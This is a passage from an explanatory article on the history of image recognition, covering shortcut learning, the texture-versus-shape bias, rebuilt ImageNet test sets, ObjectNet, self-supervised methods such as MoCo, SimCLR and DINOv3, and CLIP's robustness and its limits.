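The network seemed to perform better when the hospital was a stronger clue to the diagnosis, but none of the improvement carried over to Indiana. The shortcut may also have made the network worse there, but this is less certain because Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases and the plausible ranges for the network's performance overlap.

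Testing at a new hospital does not catch every shortcut. Zech and colleagues mention that many X-rays labelled as showing a collapsed lung also show the chest tube that doctors insert to treat it. A network that had learned to detect tubes might score well at any hospital but miss the untreated patients who most need a diagnosis.

### Texture against shape

In most photographs an object's shape and texture both indicate the same category, so a correct answer doesn't show which of them a network used. For *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) made 1,280 images in which the two conflicted, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. They used style transfer, which redraws one picture with the surface patterns of another. Ten people and four ImageNet networks sorted the images into 16 categories. The people saw each image for a fraction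 of a second, then clicked on an icon to choose a category.

The usual score for this test is the shape bias:

shape bias = shape answers ÷ (shape answers + texture answers)

If 200 of a network's answers matched the shape, 600 matched the texture and 480 matched neither (invented figures), its shape bias would be 25%, because the formula leaves out the last 480.

| | Shape bias |
|---|---|
| People | 95.9% |
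| AlexNet | 42.9% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% |

Geirhos and colleagues found two signs that networks relied on texture because of ImageNet rather than because of their convolutional design. A network restricted to patches of 9 × 9 pixels, too small to show an object's outline, still reached 70.0% top-5 accuracy on ImageNet. The team then redrew every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, which left the shapes and labels unchanged but made texture useless for identifying the object. A ResNet-50 trained on these pictures had a shape bias of 81%.

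The network trained on the painted images reached 82.6% top-5 accuracy on ordinary photographs, while a network trained on ordinary photographs reached only 16.4% on the painted images. Shape therefore transferred better than texture, though training on the painted images alone lowered top-5 accuracy on ImageNet itself, where an ordinary ResNet-50 scores 92.9%. Training on both sets and then fine-tuning on the photographs raised top-1 accuracy slightly, from 76.1% to 76.7%, and the detection score on PASCAL VOC from 70.7 to 75.1.

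Later researchers have challenged the test more than the retraining result. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, point out that the texture fills the background as well as the object, so it takes up more of the picture. The icons people clicked on were also silhouettes, which may have nudged people towards shape. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) shows images in which the supposed texture contains recognisable outlines. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) reports that removing the texture from the background raised ordinary networks' shape scores about as much as training on stylised pictures did.

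Burgert and colleagues removed one kind of information at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. When they smoothed away fine texture, a standard ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy and people kept 98%. When they cut each picture into a 6 × 6 grid and shuffled the pieces, which leaves texture intact but breaks up shape, the network kept only 28% and people kept 76%. A network that relied on texture alone would have lost little accuracy from the shuffling. Burgert and colleagues conclude that these networks depend mostly on local shape, meaning the parts and edges of an object.

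The shuffling result is good evidence against the strongest version of the texture claim, but the two sides agree more than their titles suggest. Both describe networks that depend on small pieces of a picture more than people do, and smoothing reduced the network's performance ten times as much as people's. The test used mainly pictures that a ResNet-50 had classified with high confidence, and shuffling adds artificial edges that could cause errors for other reasons.

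### Rebuilding the ImageNet test set

A much milder change than putting elephant skin on a cat also lowered accuracy. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a new test set, now called ImageNetV2, by following the original method. They took Flickr photographs from a similar period, showed workers the same kind of 48-picture grid with nearly the same instructions, and chose ten photographs for each of the 1,000 categories.

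| Method | Top-1 accuracy, original | Top-1 accuracy, new | Fall (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher vectors (hand-designed) | 35.1% | 24.1% | 11.0 |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2% | 61.9% | 12.3 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 11.3 |
| PNASNet (2018) | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 |

Chance can't explain this loss, since a sample of 10,000 photographs has a margin of error of only about one point. Recht and colleagues concluded that overfitting to the old test was also unlikely, though they could not rule out a loss that affected all models equally. Researchers had spent years choosing designs by their scores on the same 50,000 validation images, so some of their progress might have been specific to those images. If so, the newest models should have lost the most. But the models' ranking hardly changed, and each extra point on the original set corresponded to about 1.1 points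 on the new one.

They thought it more likely that the new photographs were slightly harder. They sketched a model in which every photograph has a difficulty and every network has a skill *s*. If difficulties follow a bell curve with average μ and spread σ, accuracy is

Φ((s − μ) ÷ √(σ² + 1))

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *x*. If the new set differs only in its average difficulty, every network should move by the same amount on the scale inside Φ. This is close to what happened. PNASNet moved from 0.95 to 0.59, AlexNet from 0.16 to −0.15 and the Fisher vectors from −0.38 to −0.70, which are shifts of 0.36, 0.31 and 0.32. One small increase in difficulty can thus account for most of the pattern, although the model doesn't say what made the photographs difficult.

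The way the team selected photographs clearly affected the difficulty. For each candidate, they recorded the selection frequency, the share of workers who agreed that it showed the named object, and built three test sets from the same pool:

| How they chose the photographs | Average selection frequency | Average change in top-1 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| To match the original set's frequencies | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
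| At least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| The highest in each category | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

The original set's average frequency was 0.71, so the matched set looked like the fairest copy. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, found a flaw in the matching. Recht's team had estimated each frequency from about ten workers, so the estimates were noisy. Engstrom and colleagues compare the problem to matching coins from two piles, one of coins that always land heads and one of fair coins. If you flip each coin ten times, about one fair coin in a thousand will land heads every time. Those fair coins match the rigged ones so far, but they will land heads only half the time on later flips.

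ImageNet's photographs had already passed a filter and the Flickr candidates had not, so a candidate's high score was more likely to be due to chance. In a simplified model that Engstrom and colleagues use for illustration, a set matched with *n* workers per photograph is a mix in which a share *n* ÷ (*n* + 4) resembles ImageNet and the rest resembles the unfiltered candidates. With ten workers, 29% of the new set would resemble the unfiltered candidates.

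They then showed each photograph to 40 new workers. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the original set and 80.7% for the new one, so the new set was harder. After correcting for this and for the remaining noise, they estimated that 3.6 points (plus or minus 1.5) of the 11.7-point fall were unexplained. Those points could come from overfitting, some other difference between the sets, or both.

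The reanalysis largely explains why the new photographs were harder, but not why the networks did so much worse on them. In Shankar's comparison, the five people did equally well on both sets, while the models did worse on the new one. Photographs that hurried workers select less often seem to be harder for networks than for trained people.

### Photographs taken to order

The photographs in ImageNetV2 still reflected the habits of people who post on Flickr. *ObjectNet*, by Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019), deliberately departed from those habits. The team paid Mechanical Turk workers about $10 an hour to photograph household objects at home, and a program randomly picked the room (kitchen, living room, bedroom or washroom), one of three camera angles and one of 50 rotations. An animated box on the worker's phone showed how to turn the object. Workers chose objects from written names and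 saw no example pictures, so that they would not look for, say, a typical chair.

The 5,982 workers took 95,824 photographs, and the team kept 50,000, covering 313 kinds of object. The team threw out many photographs that showed a picture of the object on a screen, which networks classified very easily. The dataset has no training set, and its licence forbids training on the images.

On the 113 categories that ObjectNet shares with ImageNet, six leading networks from 2012 to 2018 had a 40–45% drop in performance from ImageNet to ObjectNet. The newer networks did better on both sets, but the gap stayed large. Even fine-tuning on some of ObjectNet's photographs brought only small gains.

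*Contemplating real-world object classification* (2021) objects that Barbu's team tested networks on whole scenes. A kitchen may contain several things on ImageNet's list, and a network that names the wrong one has failed to find the intended object rather than failed to recognise it. The paper draws boxes around the objects in the 18,574 ObjectNet photographs in categories shared with ImageNet, and tests networks on only what is inside the boxes. Using whole scenes probably explains some of the drop in accuracy, but is unlikely to explain all of it, because most of the objects are near the centre and few are hidden, which makes ObjectNet easier than ImageNet in those respects.

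ObjectNet uses real photographs to show the combined effect of unusual rooms, angles and rotations. Its objects are all small enough to move around a house, and some of the rarer views are hard for people too, so accuracy may not drop by the same amount for other subjects.

### Eight categories instead of a thousand

Mehta and Bonner (2026) tested whether fine labels teach a network more about objects than coarse ones. In *Extremely Coarse Learning Objectives Induce Human-Aligned Representations in AI Vision Models*, they trained copies of the same network on the same million ImageNet photographs and changed only the number of categories.

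To make the coarse categories, the researchers ran the photographs through CLIP, a model trained on images paired with text, and found the direction in which its outputs varied most. They split the photographs at the median along that direction to get two categories, then split them again along the next two directions to get eight. A label from eight categories carries at most 3 bits, compared with about 10 for a label from 1,000 categories.

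Mehta and Bonner then compared the networks with people. In an existing dataset, about 12,000 participants had looked at three objects at a time and picked the odd one out, 4.7 million times in all. Their choices show which of 1,854 objects people find alike. Mehta and Bonner ranked pairs of objects by how differently each network responded to them and measured how well the ranking agreed with the human one. The network trained on eight categories agreed better than the one trained on 1,000, and better than any of the much larger pretrained models they tried. It was closer to people for 82% of the objects. It also agreed with activity in the higher visual areas of human and monkey brains at least as well as the 1,000-category network did.

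A network trained on 10,000 photographs with coarse labels matched human judgements more closely than a network trained on all the photographs with fine labels. The advantage also appeared in three newer designs.

Because CLIP had already learned a great deal from text, its categories could have passed some of that knowledge on to the networks. To address this, Mehta and Bonner made eight categories by asking whether the thing in each photograph was natural or manufactured, small or large, and found indoors or outdoors. Networks trained on these categories still matched human judgements better than networks trained on the 1,000 categories, and matched brain activity about as well, though they did slightly worse than networks trained on CLIP's categories. The eight categories still contain some prior knowledge, because the answers came from the ImageNet category names that people had already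 attached to the photographs. The choice of categories also matters, since networks trained on categories based on raw pixel values agreed with brain activity less than an untrained network did.

One likely reason for the result is that, with fine labels, confusing two terriers adds as much to the loss as confusing a terrier with a truck. Training therefore pushes the terriers apart without directly rewarding the network for keeping them closer to each other than to trucks. People judge similarity largely by broad groups such as animals, food and vehicles, so a network trained on broad groups is likely to match their judgements better.

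The study therefore suggests that fine labels are unnecessary for a human-like arrangement of objects, and may hinder it. But Mehta and Bonner say that recognising specific things clearly requires more learning than eight categories can provide, and a network can arrange objects as people do while still identifying them from local details. The study's result fits Huh's earlier finding that a network trained on 127 broad categories kept most of its value for other tasks.

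### Shape and background in 2025 and 2026

Shape is no longer a general weakness of image classifiers, but many still have it. Burgert and colleagues ran their tests on 12 networks, of which these are a selection. The figures are the share of normal accuracy that each kept:

| | Pieces shuffled in a 6 × 6 grid | Texture smoothed |
|---|---|---|
| People | 76% | 98% |
| CLIP | 76% | 95% |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 65% | 93% |
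| ResNet-50, modern training | 62% | 87% |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 28% | 80% |
| EfficientNet | 24% | 89% |
| MobileNetV3 | 22% | 76% |

The two ResNet-50 rows differ only in training. Modern training, with longer schedules and more varied image alterations, more than doubled the score after shuffling. CLIP came closest to people. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) found an effect in the same direction on a small dataset of images whose shape and texture conflicted. Standard networks still mostly followed texture, while networks trained with help from language relied markedly more on shape.

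Evidence about backgrounds is less direct. The 2025 finding that texture around an object changes a network's answer implies that ordinary classifiers still respond to the surroundings. Models trained on captions also lose accuracy when the setting or style of a picture changes, but less than ordinary classifiers do. Burgert's comparison leaves out the large multimodal language models that many people now use to interpret pictures.

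Texture is sometimes the right feature to use. Burgert and colleagues also trained networks on satellite images and found that smoothing the texture lowered accuracy sharply, which makes sense for categories like fields and housing estates. On several sets of medical images, removing colour hurt performance most, and colour can be part of the diagnosis in skin and tissue samples. Developers can't tell from labels alone whether a feature like this is a shortcut, so someone who knows the subject has to decide.

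## 2019 to 2026: learning without category labels

In 2014, soon after R-CNN showed that ImageNet pretraining helped with object detection, Alexei Efros of the University of California, Berkeley, bet Jitendra Malik, one of R-CNN's designers, that the labels were unnecessary. According to Efros's 2023 talk *The Revolution Will Not Be Supervised!*, he would win a gelato if some method matched R-CNN on PASCAL VOC by 23 September 2015 without any extra human annotations for pretraining.

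Efros had been surprised that pretraining on ImageNet helped with PASCAL, because the two datasets' categories are very different. He wondered whether the network had benefited from the labels or just from seeing another million photographs. Huh's later experiment with broad categories showed that detailed labels mattered little, but the experiment still used labels.

Efros lost the bet. In *Unsupervised Visual Representation* (2015), Doersch, working with Efros, cut pairs of patches out of photographs and trained a network to predict where the second patch had been relative to the first. Nobody had to label anything, because the program recorded each patch's position when it cut the patch out. This is self-supervised learning, in which a network trains on images alone, using a task made from the images themselves. R-CNN performed much better when it started from this network than from random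 weights, but even a later, improved version was 7.4 points behind pretraining on ImageNet's labels.

Goyal (2019), in *Scaling and Benchmarking Self Supervised Visual Representation Learning*, mentioned the gelato bet and noted that the hope behind it was still unfulfilled. Pretraining without labels, using a method called MoCo, beat pretraining with ImageNet's labels at PASCAL VOC detection in November 2019, four years after the bet's deadline.

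### How much a label tells the network

Yann LeCun had a more general reason to expect that labels would lose. A slide by LeCun (2022) puts the information in human-supplied answers at 10 to 10,000 bits per example. An ImageNet label, at about 10 bits, is at the bottom of that range. The photograph contains far more. At AlexNet's input size, with 8 bits for each colour of each pixel, it comes to

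224 × 224 × 3 × 8 ≈ 1.2 million bits

According to Synced (2019), an AI news site, LeCun argues that the number of examples a large network needs depends on how much information it has to predict. As he puts it, "The more you ask of the machine, the larger it can be." AlexNet's training labels contained about 12 million bits in total, while the photographs contain well over a trillion.

Most of those bits, though, record useless details such as the exact weave of a carpet, and a network that predicted them perfectly might still not separate dogs from cats. LeCun's argument shows that unlabelled photographs contain plenty to learn, but not which part a network should predict. The first methods to catch up with training on labels required the network to predict very little information per example.

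### Contrastive learning

Contrastive learning trains a network to recognise that two altered copies of a photograph came from the same original. A program makes two "views" of each photograph in a batch by cropping it at random and changing its colours. The network turns each view into a list of numbers. Training makes the two lists from the same photograph more similar and lists from different photographs less similar.

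The program measures how alike two lists are by their cosine similarity, *s*, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are unrelated. For view *i*, whose partner is view *j*, the loss is

loss = −ln [ e^(s(i,j)/τ) ÷ Σₖ e^(s(i,k)/τ) ]

The sum runs over every view in the batch except *i* itself. The loss is the softmax loss from supervised learning with the other views in place of the categories, so the "label" is the view that came from the same photograph. The temperature τ sets how sharply the loss distinguishes between similar and very similar views.

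Suppose a batch has three photographs, of a Samoyed, a white wolf and a teapot, which makes six views. The table takes the first Samoyed view and compares it with the other five, using invented similarities:

| Other view | Similarity | Probability at τ = 0.5 | Probability at τ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samoyed, second view | 0.8 | 0.37 | 0.84 |
| White wolf, first view | 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.11 |
| White wolf, second view | 0.5 | 0.21 | 0.04 |
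| Teapot, first view | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.001 |
| Teapot, second view | 0.0 | 0.08 | under 0.001 |

The loss is −ln 0.37, or about 0.98, at the higher temperature and 0.17 at the lower one. The program computes this loss for each of the six views and averages the results. As with category labels, the slope of the loss depends on each wrong answer's probability, so training pushes the Samoyed away from the wolf harder than from the teapot. At the lower temperature, nearly all the push is away from the wolf, the most similar wrong answer.

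The wrong answers are necessary because a network that only had to make matching views alike could give the same output for every image. Lecture slides from NYU use this constant output as the standard example of a useless solution that meets the requirement. In the batch above, a constant output would give each of the five views a probability of 0.2 and a loss of ln 5, or 1.61, so training moves away from it.

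The method also systematically and wrongly treats different photographs of the same category as unlike. If the second photograph had shown another Samoyed, the loss would have pushed their representations apart. On ImageNet this seldom matters, because only about one photograph in a thousand shares a given photograph's category.

### MoCo and SimCLR

Contrastive learning works better when a network compares each image with thousands of non-matching ones, because some of them will be hard to tell apart from it. An easy comparison, such as a Samoyed with a teapot, teaches the network little. Each extra image in a batch takes up memory on the graphics cards. *Momentum Contrast for Unsupervised Visual Representation Learning* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2019), which introduced MoCo, avoids processing them all at once by keeping a queue of outputs from recent batches and reusing them for comparison.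 With 256 photographs in a batch, a queue of 65,536 outputs covers the last 256 batches.

The difficulty is that the network changes as it learns, so old outputs are no longer comparable with new ones. MoCo therefore uses a second network to produce the queue and changes it very slowly. After each step, every weight in the second network becomes

0.999 × its old value + 0.001 × the first network's weight

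An output spends 256 steps in the queue, and in that time new values come to make up only about 23% of the second network's averaged weights. With a coefficient of 0.9 instead of 0.999, they would make up practically all of them, and in the team's tests this lowered accuracy from 59.0% to 55.2%. Without averaging, training failed.

He and colleagues pretrained a ResNet-50 this way and fine-tuned a detector on about 5,000 PASCAL VOC photographs. The looser score below counts a box as right if it overlaps the true box by at least 50%, and the stricter one requires 75%:

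| Pretraining | Score at 50% overlap | Score at 75% overlap |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1k with labels | 74.4 | 42.7 |
| ImageNet-1k without labels (MoCo) | 74.9 | 50.1 |
| A billion Instagram photographs (MoCo) | 75.6 | 51.7 |

The second row bears on the gelato bet. A network pretrained on the same photographs without labels did at least as well as one pretrained with labels, so most of the benefit detectors got from ImageNet probably came from the pictures. The advantage of training without labels was much larger under the stricter measure, which makes sense because training on category labels can discard information about an object's exact position.

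MoCo matched or beat pretraining with labels on most other detection and segmentation tasks, though it was slightly worse at labelling each pixel of PASCAL VOC's photographs. It was also clearly worse at classifying ImageNet photographs, where a linear probe on its ResNet-50 reached 60.6% top-1 accuracy, compared with about 76% for the same network trained on labels.

SimCLR, introduced in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations* (Chen, Kornblith and colleagues, 2020), narrowed this gap three months later. It replaced the queue with batches of up to 8,192 photographs, which gives each view 16,382 wrong answers. The team, which included Geoffrey Hinton, found that the choice of alterations mattered a great deal. Two crops of one photograph usually have similar colours, so a network can match them by colour without learning anything about objects. Randomly distorting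 the colours prevents this. MoCo's team had found a different shortcut, in which batch normalization leaked information between the two views, and fixed it by shuffling the photographs between graphics cards.

SimCLR's linear probe reached 76.5%, the same as an ordinary ResNet-50 trained on labels, but it needed a network four times as wide. After fine-tuning on 1% of ImageNet's labels, about 13 photographs per category, SimCLR reached 85.8% top-5 accuracy, better than AlexNet, which was trained on all the labels. When MoCo's developers adopted SimCLR's image alterations and an extra layer from its design, the accuracy of their standard ResNet-50 rose from 60.6% to 71.1%.

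These results fit LeCun's prediction about labels but not his explanation. Picking the right view out of 65,537 takes only about 16 bits, not many more than the 10 or so needed to pick one of ImageNet's 1,000 categories. The masked autoencoder, which hides most of a picture and predicts the missing pixels, is much closer to what he described. Efros called it the "current winner" in 2023 but added that it didn't seem to scale. What the network has to predict, and which differences it learns to ignore, seem to matter more than the number of bits.

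### DINO: a network that teaches itself

DINO, which Facebook researchers published in 2021, does not use the wrong answers. Its method, called self-distillation, trains a "student" network to predict the output of a "teacher" network, which is a slow-moving average of the student, much like MoCo's second network. *A Controlled Study of Self-Supervised Image and Video Pretraining under Limited Resources* (2026) describes the version used in DINO's successor, DINOv2.

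The program makes several crops of a photograph. The teacher receives a large crop and spreads a probability over a long list of prototypes, which work like categories without names. The student receives a different crop, often a small one, and has to produce the same probabilities. Suppose that there are only three prototypes, and that the teacher gives 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05 while the student gives 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The loss is

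−(0.9 ln 0.6 + 0.05 ln 0.3 + 0.05 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.64

Training then moves the student towards the first prototype. If the small crop shows only a Samoyed's ear and the large one shows most of the dog, the student can do well only by learning that that kind of ear belongs to that kind of dog.

Without wrong answers, the two networks could again settle on a constant output by assigning every photograph to the same prototype. DINOv2 prevents this by adjusting the teacher's outputs so that each batch is spread evenly over the prototypes. The result resembles supervised learning with categories that the network forms during training.

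DINOv2 trained on 142 million images. Its successor, described in *DINOv3* (Siméoni, Vo and colleagues, 2025), trained on about 1.7 billion images and has 6.7 billion weights, six times as many as DINOv2. At that size, the team met a problem that had also affected DINOv2. The network got steadily better at classifying whole images during training, but after about 200,000 steps it got worse at describing individual parts of them. The numbers representing each small patch were becoming more like those summarising the whole image.

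To counter the decline, the team used an early copy of the network, saved before the decline began. For each photograph, the program computes how similar every patch is to every other patch, once using the early copy and once using the current network. It then adds the squared differences between the two sets of similarities to the loss. The current network can keep changing its features as long as the similarities between patches stay close to those in the early copy. Scores on tasks such as outlining objects improved within 10,000 training steps.

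### DINOv3 against labels and captions

Siméoni and colleagues compared their network with the strongest alternatives. Google's ViT-22B trained on the category labels of JFT, which by then had grown to several billion images. Google's SigLIP 2 and Meta's Perception Encoder trained on images paired with text from the web. For each network, a linear probe learned to name the categories from its frozen features:

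| Network | Trained on | ImageNet | ObjectNet | Plant and animal species |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-22B | Labels | 89.5% | 74.3% | – |
| Perception Encoder | Captions | 89.3% | 80.2% | 87.0% |
| SigLIP 2 | Captions | 89.1% | 78.6% | 82.7% |
| DINOv2 | Images alone | 87.3% | 66.4% | 86.1% |
| DINOv3 | Images alone | 88.4% | 79.0% | 89.8% |

The ViT-22B figures come from another paper with a slightly different procedure, so small differences from that row mean little. DINOv3 scores about a point below the two caption-trained networks on ImageNet's original validation labels and level with them on a corrected set. It beats both at identifying species and falls between them on ObjectNet, which shows household objects photographed from odd angles. So by 2025 a network could learn features for naming things about as well without labels as with billions of labels. The probe still needed labels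 to attach names to what the network had learned.

Features like these are most useful where images are plentiful and labels are scarce. Researchers have applied the DINO method to tissue samples, medical scans and telescope images, and Siméoni's team trained a separate version on satellite photographs.

### CLIP: captions instead of categories

Training on captions falls between training on category labels and training on images alone. People have already written captions for their own purposes, so a developer gets human descriptions without hiring anyone. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, learns from captions with the contrastive loss. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) describes the model, whose developers included Ilya Sutskever, who had also worked on AlexNet.

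CLIP has one network for images and one for text, and both produce lists of numbers of the same length. A batch holds 32,768 images with their captions. The program computes the similarity between every image and every caption, about a billion pairs, and trains the networks to give the true pairs high similarity and the others low. Half of the loss measures how well the networks match each image to its caption, and the other half measures how well they match each caption to its image. In the Samoyed example above, a sentence such as "our Samoyed on the lawn" would replace the second view of the dog.

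Radford and colleagues first tried training a network to write a caption for each image. It learned to recognise ImageNet's categories three times more slowly than a simpler network that predicted only which words the caption contained. Switching from predicting words to matching whole captions to images made training a further four times as efficient. The exact words people put beside a photograph are very hard to predict, and most of them don't help identify what it shows.

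A trained CLIP model can sort pictures into categories it was not trained on, which researchers call zero-shot classification. A user writes a sentence for each category, such as "a photo of a whippet", and the text network turns each sentence into numbers. CLIP then chooses the category whose sentence is most similar to the image. Suppose a photograph has a similarity of 0.30 with "whippet", 0.27 with "Italian greyhound" and 0.18 with "sofa". CLIP multiplies these similarities by a learned factor, which can go up to 100. At 100, the three scores are 30, 27 and 18, and the softmax gives "whippet" a probability of 0.95.

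With this method CLIP matched the ImageNet accuracy of the original ResNet-50 without training on any of the 1.28 million labelled photographs. A 2017 attempt to do the same with phrases from captions had reached only 11.5%. CLIP also removed a restriction on earlier networks trained on hashtags and rough labels, which could predict only the categories their developers had fixed in advance.

Google's SigLIP changed the loss to treat each pairing of an image with a caption as a separate yes-or-no question, so the program no longer has to compare every score with the rest of the batch. The question is, by coincidence, close to the one ImageNet's workers answered.

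### Was it the language or the photographs?

CLIP also lost much less accuracy than usual on photographs that differed from ImageNet's. *Multimodal Deep Learning*, a 2023 textbook, describes a comparison between CLIP and a ResNet-101 with the same ImageNet accuracy. As the test pictures became less like ImageNet's, the ResNet's accuracy fell steeply and CLIP's fell only a little. Radford and colleagues found that zero-shot CLIP models reduced the gap between accuracy on ImageNet and accuracy on less similar test sets by up to 75%. Most of this gain disappeared when they fitted CLIP to ImageNet's labels.

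Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, asked what caused the gain. They measured it with a quantity called effective robustness:

ρ = accuracy on the shifted set − β(accuracy on ImageNet)

Here β gives the accuracy expected on the shifted set from an ordinary network with the same ImageNet score. Most networks trained on ImageNet lose about 12 points on ImageNetV2, the rebuilt test set, and CLIP models lose about 6. If an ordinary network and a CLIP model both score 75% on ImageNet, they will score about 63% and 69% on ImageNetV2, so the CLIP model's effective robustness is about 6 points.

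The team considered five explanations: the number of training images, the kind of images, learning from language, using language to define the categories at test time, and the contrastive loss. Earlier work had ruled out the number of images, because training on a random sample of the same data lowers accuracy on both test sets but leaves a network on the same line.

To test the effect of language, the team needed photographs with both labels and captions. They recovered the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 of ImageNet's training photographs and trained CLIP on these image-text pairs. It reached 31.5% on ImageNet and 9.1% on ObjectNet. An ordinary network with the same ImageNet accuracy would score about the same on ObjectNet, and CLIP was no more robust than such a network on the other test sets.

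They then ran the reverse experiment on 15 million captioned Flickr photographs, which were much more varied than ImageNet's. They pretrained a network with SimCLR on the images alone, then searched the captions for ImageNet's category names and fine-tuned the network on the matching images, using those names as labels. The result was about as accurate as CLIP trained on the same data, although no language model was involved. The team concluded that CLIP's robustness came almost entirely from its more varied photographs. Language helped indirectly, because captions let researchers use such photographs without anyone sorting them into categories.

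A weakness of the first experiment is that 94% of the Flickr texts contained the category name, so the captions may have added little to the labels. Richer descriptions might have done more. But DINOv3's results support the team's conclusion. It scores nearly 13 points higher than DINOv2 on ObjectNet, and its image network learned from a larger and more varied collection without text. The network was also much larger, so the data may not explain the whole gain. *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) likewise describes CLIP models trained on ImageNet's own captions as not robust, and reports that models trained on web data lose some, but not all, of their robustness when fine-tuned on ImageNet.

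OpenAI has not released CLIP's training data, so outsiders can't check whether it included many of the test images or close copies, which could have inflated the gain. The gain is also specific to natural changes, such as a different source of photographs or a drawing in place of a photograph. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) found that CLIP generally did no better than standard networks on other kinds of shift. One would expect this if the web images used to train CLIP already included sketches, paintings and badly framed snapshots, which are new to a network trained on ImageNet.

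### What people still supply

Learning without labels still depends on human choices. Somebody took each of these photographs and thought it worth posting, so the subject is large, well lit and roughly central more often than it would be by chance. Developers then choose which photographs to use, and their choices affect the results a lot.

Early self-supervised methods trained mostly on ImageNet's photographs with the labels removed, but the workers' votes had still decided which pictures to include. *Divide and Contrast* (Tian, Hénaff and van den Oord, 2021) found that contrastive learning produced noticeably worse features from less carefully selected web images. Even the Instagram photographs that MoCo used had hashtags related to ImageNet's categories.

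DINOv3 started from about 17 billion public Instagram images. The developers used DINOv2 to group them by similarity and sampled evenly from the groups, so that common subjects would not crowd out rare ones. They added images that resembled those in existing research datasets, and then some research datasets themselves, including ImageNet. In a shorter test run, this selection gave much better features than the unselected images did:

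| Training images | ImageNet | Plant and animal species | Paris landmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unselected Instagram images | 84.8 | 70.1 | 63.3 |
| The developers' mixture | 87.2 | 87.0 | 85.9 |

One in ten of DINOv3's training steps used only photographs from ImageNet-1k. With 4,096 photographs per step and a million steps, the network trained on each of ImageNet's 1.28 million training photographs about 320 times, and on a typical Instagram photograph about twice. Siméoni and colleagues write that DINOv3 "learns purely from images". This is true of the loss, but the photographs it trained on most often were the ones that Mechanical Turk workers had approved more than a decade before.

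CLIP's developers made similar choices when they collected their 400 million image-text pairs. They searched for text containing any of 500,000 queries and took up to 20,000 pairs for each. The queries were mostly common words and article titles from the English Wikipedia, plus every WordNet synset not already on the list. WordNet, the source of ImageNet's categories, therefore also influenced which images CLIP was trained on.

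People also decide how to alter the photographs. Efros argues that this choice "is itself supervision". SimCLR's colour distortion trains the network to treat colour as irrelevant to what a thing is. That suits sofas, but not telling ripe fruit from unripe, or the tissue samples in which Burgert's team found that colour mattered most. Its cropping trains the network to treat part of a scene as equivalent to the whole.

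Lastly, people supply the tests. One such test, a linear probe on ImageNet, trains a classifier on all 1.28 million labels. Efros called his own group's early use of it a "big mistake", because the supposedly simple classifier has about 2,000 weights for each of 1,000 categories, or 2 million in all. A classifier that size can learn a good deal itself, so it is a less clean test of what the network had already learned.

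### What captions leave out

A network trained on captions learns from what people thought worth mentioning. Someone who posts a picture of a whippet on a sofa may write "Sunday afternoon with Biscuit". Hardly anyone would add that the dog is facing left, that one ear is folded, or that the sofa is nearer to the camera than the lamp, because viewers can see these details in the picture.

The contrastive loss makes this worse. CLIP only has to pick the right caption from 32,768, and "whippet on a sofa" is usually enough for that. A network that recorded which way the dog was facing would gain nothing unless some captions mentioned it. *EA-Swin* (2026), a paper on detecting AI-generated video, says more generally that text may not capture fine spatial detail or low-level image properties.

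Siméoni and colleagues provide the best evidence, because they tested the image networks directly, with at most a simple classifier on top. The first column below measures how well the network's outlines of things in a scene match the true ones. The second is the error in estimating distance from the camera, so lower is better. The third is the share of photographs in which the network's features, with no further training, were enough to locate an object. The fourth measures how well the network finds other pictures of the same Oxford landmark:

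| Network | Trained on | Outlines | Distance error | Locating objects | Same landmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP 2 | Captions | 42.7 | 0.494 | 20.5 | 25.1 |
| Perception Encoder | Captions | 38.9 | 0.590 | 14.2 | 32.7 |
| DINOv2 | Images alone | 49.5 | 0.372 | 55.6 | 58.2 |
| DINOv3 | Images alone | 55.9 | 0.309 | 66.1 | 60.7 |

The networks that were equally good at naming objects differ widely in how well they locate them. Even a small version of the original DINO located an object in 61.1% of photographs, three times the figure for SigLIP 2, which was trained on about 40 billion image-text pairs.

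*Technical Report for the ICRA 2026 GOOSE 2D Fine-Grained Semantic Segmentation Challenge*, one team's account of its entry in a robotics competition, reports the same ordering. Among networks of equal size that had to label every pixel of outdoor scenes, those pretrained on images alone came first, followed by those trained on captions. In another comparison, a DINOv3 network with 840 million weights scored 74.68%, while a label-trained network with 3 billion weights scored 66.05%. These two networks differ in design as well as training, so the labels may not account for the whole gap.

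These comparisons don't show how much of the weakness comes from the captions and how much from the loss. CLIP compresses a whole picture into one list of numbers and compares it with a whole sentence, which would blur positions even if every caption described them perfectly. The two causes suggest different remedies, better captions for the first and a different training task for the second.

### Simple questions about pictures

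Multimodal large language models usually combine an image network with a language model that answers questions about an image using the image network's output. If the image network has discarded the direction a dog is facing, the language model can only guess that direction.

MMVP, a test from 2024, checks for this failure by asking about the differences between paired photographs that are nearly identical to CLIP but visibly different to people. BLINK, from the same year, collects questions that people can answer at a glance, such as which of two marked points is closer to the camera. Models at the time did far worse than people on both tests.

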